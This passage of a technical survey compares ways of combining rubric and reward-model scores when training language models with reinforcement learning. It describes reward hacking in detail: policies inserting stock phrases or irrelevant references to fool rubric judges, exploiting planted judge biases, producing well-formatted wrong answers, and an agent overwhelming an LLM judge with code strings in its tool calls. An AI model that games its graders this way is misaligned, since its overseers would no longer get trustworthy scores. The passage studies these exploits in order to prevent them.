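| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping alone, without changing the criteria's wording, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. It also raised coverage, even though the weighted sum targets that kind of score directly. Results were similar for the larger Qwen3-8B. Its appropriateness was 29.5 under the weighted sum and 45.8 under ProRubric, and grouping alone produced 11.4 points of that 16.3-point difference. Failure clauses seem to matter less, since removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points,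 which is within the variation between seeds.

The edits to untrained answers suggest that grouping helps by removing the gain from naming an extra item, which changed the reward by −0.3 points with grouped criteria instead of +7.3. The penalty for deleting the key recommendation stayed about as small as before, at 0.8 points, probably because the answers had often failed that group already and had no credit there to lose.

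### Length, weights, KL penalty and judge

Halving the length limit made the weighted-sum policy's answers 42 percent shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point, even though physicians' criteria penalize verbosity.

Changing the weights didn't improve appropriateness either. It stayed at 25.3 when the researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, set those of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave needless tests a negative weight. But only 13.5 percent of the criteria counted as critical, so the others together probably still outweighed them. A much larger weight on the critical criteria might have helped.

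The effect of a KL penalty depended on the reward:

| KL coefficient | Weighted sum: appropriateness | Weighted sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

The researchers conclude that the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning. That conclusion fits the results for the weighted sum but seems too strong for ProRubric. With a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric kept almost half of its gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness relative to the untrained model. This is arguably the best policy in the table for a developer who cares about both scores.

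The choice of evaluation judge affected the size of the effects more than their direction. GPT-5.6-luna, a much stricter judge, scored appropriateness at 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 after training with the weighted sum, 22.4 with the grouped original criteria and 20.3 with ProRubric. By its scores, grouping helps and the rewriting adds nothing. Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same model family as the training judge, recorded a much smaller fall under the weighted sum, from 78.0 to 69.8. This is consistent with the training judge having errors that the policy learned to exploit.

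### How conjunction changes the incentive

Suppose the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the other criteria. Under a weighted sum, raising $p_i$ increases the expected reward at a constant rate, the criterion's share of the total weight. Under conjunction, the rate is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in G_k,\, j \neq i} p_j.$$

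Under strict aggregation, meeting a criterion is worth the weight of its whole group multiplied by the chance that the rest of the group holds. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria. If the policy meets each of the other three 30 percent of the time, improving the fourth is worth about a tenth as much as under the weighted sum. If it meets each of them 80 percent of the time, improving the fourth is worth about twice as much as under the weighted sum. The two methods value the improvement equally when there is a one-in-four chance that the other three all hold.

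The formula also gives the most weight to improving the weakest criterion in a group. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, a small improvement in the third criterion raises the formula's value 4.5 times as much as the same improvement in either of the others. The minimum similarly favors the weakest criterion within a single response, but here the weakest criterion is the one the policy meets least often across many responses.

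As with the minimum, a criterion that the policy almost never meets keeps the policy from learning the others in its group. Smaller groups reduce this problem, because the policy can still learn from groups that don't contain that criterion. But since ProRubric adds up the groups' rewards, smaller groups also leave more room for a high reward in one group to make up for a low reward in another.

### One group for everything

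The variant that puts all criteria in one group removes that last form of compensation. It corresponds to the minimum over all pass/fail criteria, with the judge giving one verdict on the entire rubric. It matched ProRubric's appropriateness score of 36.9 but scored 1.5 points lower on coverage. In about two thirds of its groups of eight answers, all eight got the same reward, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal.

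That is still far more learning than Tyagi and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward produced. The absence of a KL penalty may partly explain the difference. The verdict is probably also more lenient than a literal minimum, because the judge reads a rewritten description instead of checking 25 criteria and rejecting the answer for any miss. If a policy met each of 25 criteria independently with probability 0.8, about 97 percent of groups of eight answers would contain none that met all 25.

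The result with one group also casts doubt on the researchers' claim that compensation between groups explains why ProRubric stays 17 points below the untrained model. Such compensation is impossible with only one group, yet appropriateness was unchanged and the answers were still three times as long as the untrained model's. Something else must account for most of the remaining gap.

A likely explanation is that the rubrics leave out some requirements, which no way of combining scores can then enforce. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Appropriateness rose to 43.1 under ProRubric and to 44.1 under the single overall score. The comparison somewhat overstates the new criterion's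 benefit, because the criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria used for grading and carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group.

Reinforcement learning may also be the wrong method for these data. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate high-scoring answers that come with RubricHub raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about equal to ProRubric's. But imitation did worse outside medicine. The larger imitating model lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science questions, while both the weighted sum and ProRubric gained about 7.

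### Does the conjunction have to be strict?

Two softer rewards did as well as hard conjunction. One graded each ProRubric group from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail, and the other had the judge read the original checklist and give a single score from 1 to 10. A judge giving an overall score can let strengths offset weaknesses, yet the single-score reward reached 47.6 at the larger model size, slightly above ProRubric. The researchers therefore don't claim that hard conjunction is the better choice. Their evidence is against scoring every criterion separately and adding the results, and it doesn't establish that the lowest score should decide.

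The benefit also varied by subject. For a comparison across domains, the researchers graded appropriateness with four general criteria, including whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids padding. The changes from the untrained model were:

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

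In science, the full ProRubric method, which groups the criteria and rewrites them, recovered 7.5 points. Grouping the original criteria, rewriting them one by one, or using one overall score recovered at most 3.2. The science criteria require real work, such as deriving a threshold energy, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Relevant material that nobody had requested did raise the reward, so the policy was padding its answers with it. Science rubrics also averaged 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so the subject may not be the cause of the difference.

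The science answers may not have gotten worse. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the weighted-sum policy's science answers over the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 90 percent of the pairs it decided. The weighted-sum answers are longer and more complete, and people may reasonably disagree on whether the added completeness is worth the extra reading. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum at both model sizes.

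A strict reward shows its clearest advantage in instruction following. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on prompts with several requirements each. The model scored 58.1 on their benchmark when trained with an all-or-nothing reward, compared with 53.6 when rewarded for the fraction of requirements met and 55.7 with a mixture of the two. The benchmark also counts an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement, which favors the all-or-nothing reward.

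But Tyagi and colleagues also measured full compliance, and the weighted sum did better on it. The difference may come from how often the policy succeeded before training. Llama 4 Maverick, the model that He and colleagues improved by 6.7 points, already met every requirement on about half of the benchmark prompts, so a typical group would contain both successes and failures. The models that Tyagi and colleagues trained started with success rates below 20 percent on image questions and in the low single digits on medical ones. He and colleagues also trained their judge on human verdicts, which matters more for a strict reward because a single false "No" removes all the credit.

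Another way to reduce the problem is to direct the penalty at the part of the answer that broke a rule. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a second model to predict which tokens are relevant to each constraint. If a prompt forbids mathematical formulas, the penalty falls mainly on the formula's tokens. GRPO then adds half of the resulting token-level advantage to the usual advantage, which can come from the all-or-nothing reward or from the fraction of constraints met. The token-level advantage compares tokens within one answer, so the policy can still learn when every answer in the group fails and the all-or-nothing rewards are equal.

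### The log-sigmoid sum as a logical AND

Scoring the chance that a response is good on every property predates rubric rewards. Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 method of centering scores on a reference response was discussed earlier, derived this score for reward models trained on human preferences.

They start from the policy that would be best under a KL penalty with coefficient $\gamma$. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $u$ the reward, this policy is

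$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{u(y)/\gamma}.$$

Now suppose the goal is to keep the starting model's distribution but restrict it to good responses. By Bayes' rule, the target is proportional to $\pi_0(y)$ times the probability that $y$ is good. At $\gamma = 1$, the two match if $u(y)$ is the logarithm of that probability. For several properties, "good" means better than the reference on all of them. If people judge each property independently once they have the prompt and response in front of them, the joint probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

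$$u(y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

In the earlier pair of responses, the balanced one had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and the other had 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the raw logits leaves their relative frequency unchanged, while adding the log-sigmoids multiplies the balanced response's frequency relative to the other by about 1.8 (0.81 / 0.446).

The independence assumption determines how strict this AND is. Without it, the probability that a response is good on both properties can lie anywhere between $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The upper limit applies when the judgments overlap as much as possible, so that everyone who approves of the response on the harder property also approves on the easier one. Minimum aggregation is therefore also a logical AND, for judgments that overlap in this way.

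The choice of assumption doesn't affect the order of the two responses in the example, but it can when there are more rules. A response with a probability of 0.9 on each of ten rules has a joint probability of 0.35 under independence, while one with 0.4 on a single rule and 0.99 on the other nine has 0.37. The log-sigmoid sum ranks the second response higher, even though it probably fails that single rule. The minimum ranks the first higher, 0.9 to 0.4. The sum is right if the judgments are independent, because ten small risks add up, but the minimum is closer to the truth if the same careless sentence would cause most of the failures.

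Wang and colleagues tested the sum on a dataset of conversations that people had labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a small reward model for each property and a larger one for evaluation. A response counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median response on both properties. They compared the sum with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores.

One experiment skipped policy training and instead sampled up to 191 responses per prompt, then picked the one with the highest combined score. The log-sigmoid sum did best here too, and it picked responses whose two scores were closer together. Picking among the starting model's own responses leaves little room for reward hacking, so most of the gain probably came from the AND rather than from reduced reward hacking.

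In reinforcement learning, the advantage grew as policies moved further from the starting model. The log-sigmoid also helped by flattening out at high scores. Improving a response from a 99 percent to a 99.9 percent chance of beating the reference makes it ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the log-sigmoid. When the researchers trained on one property at a time, this flattening reduced two familiar exploits, turning every answer into a list and telling the user to see a professional. The improvement in training therefore comes from both less compensation between properties and less exploitation of the reward models. The experiments used two properties and did not test the minimum.

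### Gating on essential criteria

Designers can also be strict only about the rules that matter most. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. Its rubrics mark each criterion as essential or additional, and scores run from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it is the weighted sum of all criteria. Meeting additional criteria can thus raise the reward of an acceptable answer and make up for one partly met essential criterion, but it can't rescue an answer that gets an essential point wrong.

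The method raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points more than a standard reward for correct final answers did, depending on the training data. The method combines the gate with automatic checks of extracted answers and a specially trained judge. Yu and colleagues didn't test the gate separately, so its own effect is unknown.

The gate may also be stricter than it looks, because the method stretches each criterion's scores within the group before applying the gate. If all responses pass a criterion but with different scores, the best one gets 1 and the worst gets 0.5, which counts as partly met. Taken literally, the formulas give zero reward to a response that passes two essential criteria comfortably but isn't the best in its group on either. This can happen with graded criteria, such as how closely a transcribed text matches the original, but not with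 pass/fail ones.

### Dependencies between criteria

Some criteria only make sense if another one holds. A rubric might give credit for explaining that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal, and further credit for concluding that low potassium is unlikely to be causing the symptoms. A response that gets the first point wrong shouldn't earn much for the second. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "false credit propagation" to mean the error of counting a criterion when its precondition is missing. The error also affects penalties, as when a response loses points for omitting a medical disclaimer even though it gave no medical advice.

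Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of such dependencies for each rubric before training. Each criterion $i$ starts with the judge's score $p_i$, and GEAR reduces it according to how well the response meets the preconditions:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big).$$

The product runs over the preconditions $j$ of criterion $i$, and $q_j$ is the adjusted score of precondition $j$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s credit that remains if precondition $j$ fails completely. It is 0.6 for weak preconditions, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 when the precondition decides whether the criterion applies. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with $q_i$ in place of $p_i$.

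Suppose the conclusion about potassium scores 0.9 and depends strongly on the explanation. If the explanation scores 0.1, GEAR lowers the conclusion's score to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. Hard gating, which gives no credit unless the precondition passes, would lower it to zero. The two methods differ more when the judge is unsure. If the explanation scores 0.45, GEAR gives the conclusion about 0.50, while a gate with a threshold of 0.5 gives it zero.

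Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO and averaged their scores over benchmarks for medicine, writing and law:

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, preconditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

GEAR scored 6 to 7 points higher than the weighted sum, while hard gating on the same graphs scored more than 2 points lower. A graph with randomly rewired dependencies did slightly worse than no graph, so reducing credit at random doesn't help. The gains were still 5 to 6 points when Lv and colleagues used each benchmark's own evaluation procedure. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's responses in 73 percent of non-tied pairs.

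Hard gating seems to fail because it discards too much deserved credit. In 300 human-labeled cases, it kept only 23 percent of the credit for criteria whose preconditions held, while GEAR kept 65 percent. GEAR let through a little undeserved credit, about an eighth as much as the weighted sum did. Strengthening GEAR's reductions cut this further but lowered the benchmark average, from 72.6 to 68.0 at the strongest setting.

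The third row of the table may help explain why hard gating failed here while conjunctive groups worked in ProRubric. Writing a precondition into a criterion also creates a conjunction, but the judge considers both parts together and gives one verdict, as it does for a ProRubric group. Hard gating combines separate verdicts, so their errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of the criteria that a response meets, and these errors are independent, a fully compliant response has about a 60 percent chance of passing ten separate checks.

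## How a policy fools the rule model that holds the score down

Strict aggregation removes the reward for trading one rule against another only if the rule scores are right. A policy can also raise a score without following the rule any better, by writing something that the rule model overrates. To see when the minimum encourages this, split the score on rule $i$ into two parts:

$$s_i(y) = c_i(y) + e_i(y).$$

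Here $c_i(y)$ is the true compliance of response $y$ (the score a perfect rule model would give), and $e_i(y)$ is the actual model's error. The errors that matter depend on a feature the policy can learn to produce, such as a stock phrase.

The reward depends only on the sum of compliance and error, so a gain of 0.1 in the binding score is worth the same from either source. The policy learns whichever is easier to find and repeat. A phrase that triggers the error and already turns up in one of 16 sampled responses is easier to learn than a correct diagnosis that the policy almost never reaches.

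### A phrase worth half a point

As an invented example, suppose a response has true scores of 0.8 for clarity, 0.3 for evidence and 0.7 for brevity, and the rule models score it correctly. Adding the words "according to the latest research" then raises the evidence score by 0.5 without adding any evidence. The average rises from 0.60 to 0.77, a gain of 0.17. The minimum rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a gain of 0.4 rather than 0.5 because brevity now has the lowest score. The gains in the log-mean-exp fall in between, at 0.19, 0.25 and 0.35 for temperatures of 1, 0.3 and 0.1.

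Real evidence worth 0.5 would earn exactly the same, so the minimum doesn't make fooling the evidence model more attractive than satisfying it. What it changes is the comparison with work on the other rules. Here is a GRPO group of four responses:

| Response | True scores | Measured scores | Advantage (average) | Advantage (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 | −1.41 | −0.90 |
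| Adds the phrase | 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | +0.94 | +1.51 |
| Adds some real evidence | 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 | −0.47 | +0.30 |
| Perfects clarity and brevity | 1.0, 0.3, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.3, 1.0 | +0.94 | −0.90 |

Under the average, using the phrase scores the same as perfecting the other two rules. Under the minimum, it scores higher than perfecting them, and higher than a real but smaller improvement in evidence. That real improvement still gets a positive advantage under the minimum, which it doesn't under the average.

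Once the policy uses the phrase routinely, brevity sets the minimum. Better evidence then no longer raises the reward, and true compliance on evidence could even fall from 0.3 to 0.2 without lowering it. This lasts until the other scores catch up with the inflated evidence score. An average would still reward better evidence, at least until the measured score reached its ceiling, but it would also reward inflating the score up to that ceiling. Under the minimum, the policy has no reason to push the inflated score far above the next-lowest one.

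### Where the easily fooled model sits

This may make the minimum a bad choice, depending on which rule the easily fooled model scores and whether that model tends to score too high or too low.

**The easily fooled model scores the binding rule.** In this case, as in the example, taking the minimum usually creates a stronger incentive to exploit the model than averaging does. Suppose an exploit adds $\Delta$ to the lowest of $m$ scores, and the next-lowest score is higher by a gap $g$. The average rises by $\Delta/m$, and the minimum rises by $\Delta$ or $g$, whichever is smaller. With more than one rule, the minimum therefore rises more than the average whenever $g > \Delta/m$. If two rules tie for the lowest score, fooling the model for only one of them doesn't raise the minimum.

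How often the rule binds, meaning how often it has the lowest score, matters at least as much. If ten independent scores are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a phrase that adds up to 0.5 to one particular score raises the average by 0.038 in expectation but the minimum by only 0.009, because that rule binds just a tenth of the time. When it does bind, the phrase raises the minimum by about 0.09 and the average by 0.05. (The two aggregate rewards vary by similar amounts, so GRPO's normalization doesn't change the comparison much.) An easily fooled model is therefore less of a problem under the minimum than under the average if its rule binds no more often than the others. The problem is worst when a rule is easy to fake but hard to follow, because a rule that is hard to follow binds often.

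**The easily fooled model overrates responses from the start.** A safety model that gives 0.9 to nearly everything rarely sets the minimum, so the policy gains little from fooling it or from being safer. An average still rewards safer responses as long as the model scores them slightly higher. If the policy later raises all its other scores above 0.9, the safety score becomes the minimum, and fooling the safety model then raises the combined score.

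A related failure appears in an experiment where the true reward is known. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The explanation has to cite the features of the request that decided the outcome. A request can take only 124,416 forms, so the researchers could compute which features mattered. They trained each policy on a deliberately flawed checker while an exact checker scored the same responses.

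One checker looked only at whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every response did and got full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal. The true score drifted from 0.731 to 0.714, while training on the exact checker raised it to 0.871. When the experiment was repeated with a second random seed, the shortfall relative to exact training was as large as with a checker that the policy had actively exploited. Under a minimum, the other rules would keep training the policy, which could be worse for the neglected rule. For example, if completeness sets the minimum and safety doesn't, the policy may learn to add dangerous detail.

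**The model underrates good responses.** Its score then holds down the reward for exactly the responses that deserve a high one. Suppose a safety model gives 0.4 to any answer that names a drug dose, even a correct one. An excellent answer with a dose scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and a vague one scores 0.6 on all three rules. The excellent answer has the higher average, 0.73 to 0.6, but the vague one has the higher minimum, 0.6 to 0.4. Under the minimum, the policy therefore adapts to the safety model's error by learning to leave out doses, although this wouldn't usually be called fooling the model.

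For a single checker, underrating responses seems less harmful than overrating them. Arunkumar and colleagues found that overrating checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as underrating ones for the same amount of error in ranking responses. A replication on other hardware and models also found overrating more harmful, but was too imprecise to confirm the ratio. One checker, which used an outdated version of the access program, scored responses more than 0.3 too low by the end of training but did no measurable harm, because it still ranked them nearly correctly. The researchers recommend leaning toward underrating when a designer has to choose.

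That advice may fail for a minimum, where a model that scores too low can set the reward even if it ranks responses perfectly on its own rule.

In their experiments with corrupted verdicts, Montero and colleagues simulated a harsh judge by turning a quarter of the passes on the weakest criterion into failures. Under the strict minimum, that criterion's weight rose from 0.92 to 1.17 times an equal share, while under their soft minimum it rose only from 1.01 to 1.06. They had first standardized each criterion's scores, which removes the drop in its average score, so the effect on raw scores could be much larger.

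### Exploits that cost another rule

The minimum can discourage exploits because a high reward requires high scores on all rules at once, and an exploit that raises one score often lowers others. Suppose only a long list of irrelevant references fools the evidence model. The list raises the evidence score from 0.3 to 0.8 but lowers brevity from 0.7 to 0.25. The average across all the rules still rises slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62, but the minimum falls from 0.3 to 0.25, so the exploit lowers the reward. In general, an exploit raises the minimum only if it leaves every other score above the old minimum.

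*Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes training an agent with the benchmark's automatic checker as the reward. The agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls. The strings overwhelmed the language model that judged the calls, and it passed answers that should have failed. Adding a general check on style ended the exploit. Such a check works best when high scores elsewhere can't make up for failing it.

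Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment also provides some support. One of their flawed checkers measured only recall, the share of the deciding features that an explanation cites. The policy responded by citing more features, relevant or not, and the checker's score reached 0.974 while the true score fell to 0.692. The exact reward is mostly the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of cited features that are relevant. The harmonic mean is a soft minimum, and padding an explanation with irrelevant features lowers precision. Policies trained on the exact reward cited fewer features as training went on. But both components of that reward were exact, and the researchers didn't test an ordinary average of the two.

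A policy can also easily exploit an average, even when every score is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math problems with equal weights for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which would score zero under a minimum.

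Neither argument helps when an exploit has no side effect that another rule model can detect. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simulated robots. A model generates several candidate movements, and an imperfect simulator predicts what each would do. One strict selection rule discards every movement predicted to be unsafe, then picks the remaining one with the most progress on the task. Yet the number of decisions in which this rule chose a movement that was actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger pool contains more dangerous movements that look safe and score well.

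Choosing from more candidates isn't the same as training, but both search harder for high scores. The missed dangers also became more common when Khattar and colleagues used a weighted sum, so the strict rule didn't cause them, though it couldn't remove them either.

### How rubric judges get fooled

Real judges make enough exploitable errors for this to be a practical problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers on the same criteria, for evaluation only. Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

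With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. By the end, the panel considered most of the policy's newly gained credit undeserved. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate with GPT-4o-mini also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

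The panel can also be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical and scientific experts about as often as the individual panel members did, so some of its supposed errors may be the panel's. The result for GPT-4o-mini is more secure because a separate test supports it. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

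Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of the 53,447 undeserved credits and sorted the explanations into three patterns:

- In 36.0 percent of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a compound criterion. Usually the criterion required two things and the answer contained one.
- In 34.6 percent, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a recommendation without the required reason.
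- In 29.4 percent, the judge accepted a related concept, or any mention of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of patterns was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy can earn these credits simply by doing the easy part of what a criterion asks, or by writing something related, because the judge gives credit as if the criterion were met. This is an obvious strategy for a policy whose reward depends on one criterion it can't fully meet.

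The first pattern is a particular concern for conjunctive aggregation because it creates compound criteria. In one example, ProRubric, the method from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, combined 32 criteria into four groups, so each verdict covered about eight requirements. Telling the judge to be strict may not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed their judge in the grading prompt to reject a criterion if any part was missing, except in lists of examples, but missing parts were still the largest single cause of undeserved credit.

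Grouping also changes how much reward an exploit gains. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it removed the reward for merely naming an item, but it leaves a strong incentive to fake the last requirement in a nearly complete group. If seven of eight equally weighted requirements hold, faking the eighth raises the score eight times as much as it would under a weighted sum. Checking each requirement separately would avoid compound verdicts, but wrong rejections would then accumulate, as they probably did in the hard gating that Lv and colleagues tested.

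A more accurate judge doesn't fix a rubric that leaves things out. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 5 percent to constraints on what it should avoid. Compliance with those constraints fell from 59.4 to 53.0 percent. Taking the minimum of the rule scores might help with them, since breaking one would lower the reward whatever its weight.

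### Planting a bias in the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer the judges' errors from disagreements. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment in which the error is known. One judge scores a response on its rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the total, while the researchers track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

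They planted four preferences, one at a time: for specific words, for phrases of blessing, for self-praise and for a particular format. They tested each on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table shows when the exploit took hold and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means good responses contained the feature more often than poor ones.

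| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which the exploit took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |

Policies tended to discover a feature sooner if it already accompanied good answers, probably because ordinary training reinforced the two together. The pattern holds within both datasets, though there were only six runs. Two runs produced no exploit, blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that in these runs the feature was too rare in the policy's responses for training to reinforce it.

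After the policy discovered an exploit, the speed at which it spread depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When simply asked, Qwen3-4B produced the required words, blessings and self-praise at least 95 percent of the time but the format only 66 percent, and the format exploit spread much more slowly than the others. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made little difference to this speed, although a larger bonus led to earlier discovery.

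In the example with the stock phrase, switching from the average to the minimum raised the value of the exploit from 0.17 to 0.4, a somewhat smaller change than raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0. If the result about bonus size also applies here, the minimum should make a policy find an exploit of the binding rule sooner without making the exploit spread much faster afterward. But CHERRL adds its bonus to the total on every response, whereas under a minimum the bonus counts only when the rule binds. If a rule seldom binds, its model's weakness could stay hidden for a long time.

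The exploits hurt the policy's performance. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the policy's score there from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for specific words raised it only to 44.4, and training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### The missing comparison

No study published by late 2026 appears to have compared how often policies trained on the average, a soft minimum and the minimum of the same rule scores fool each rule model. The exploitation rate could be used for this comparison, as could the "overclaim fraction" that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks, which is the share of criteria that the training judge passes and a stronger judge rejects. But both studies train on weighted averages.

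Montero and colleagues come closest. They compared all three formulas on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using standardized scores, five random seeds per setting and a soft minimum whose temperature fell from 2 to 0.5 during training. These are the average HealthBench scores at the best checkpoint of each run and at the end:

| Policy size | Average: best, final | Soft minimum: best, final | Minimum: best, final |
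|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.180, 0.136 |
| 7 billion | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.190, 0.041 |
| 14 billion | 0.207, 0.042 | 0.254, 0.217 | 0.243, 0.157 |

Benchmark scores fell late in training under every formula, most under the average and least under the soft minimum. The strict minimum did no worse than the average at the end, which is evidence against the concern that it is always easier to exploit. Reward hacking would produce late declines like these, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which policies often fooled in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues. But a benchmark score can also fall for other reasons, such as unstable training, and the decline doesn't show which criteria a policy faked. The corrupted verdicts don't settle the question either, because Montero and colleagues flipped them regardless of what the response contained. They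 point out that this tests unreliable judges rather than exploitable ones.

A direct test would be to plant a CHERRL-style bonus in one rule model and train a policy with each formula, once with the bonus on a rule that usually has the lowest score and once with it on a rule that rarely does. If the analysis above is right, the minimum should speed up the exploit in the first case and delay or prevent it in the second.

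## A soft minimum in training: scoring reasoning by its worst step

Researchers have compared sums, averages and minimums more directly in training on mathematics, where the scores belong to the steps of one solution. A *process reward model* reads a problem and the solution so far, and scores the latest step for correctness. When developers use this model to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score. Reinforcement learning, however, usually adds up the rewards of all steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this sum is the main reason policies learn to exploit step scores. The paper's method, PURE, replaces the sum with a soft minimum.

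### From step scores to the worst step

In step-by-step training, each step has a *return*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the solution. The higher a step's return, the more likely training makes that step. PURE keeps this sum but first transforms the scores. If a solution has $n$ steps with scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, step $i$ gets

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i,$$

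where $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its score and all other scores become zero. Every step up to and including the worst one then has a return equal to the lowest score. Later steps have a return of zero, because they can't have caused the worst step.

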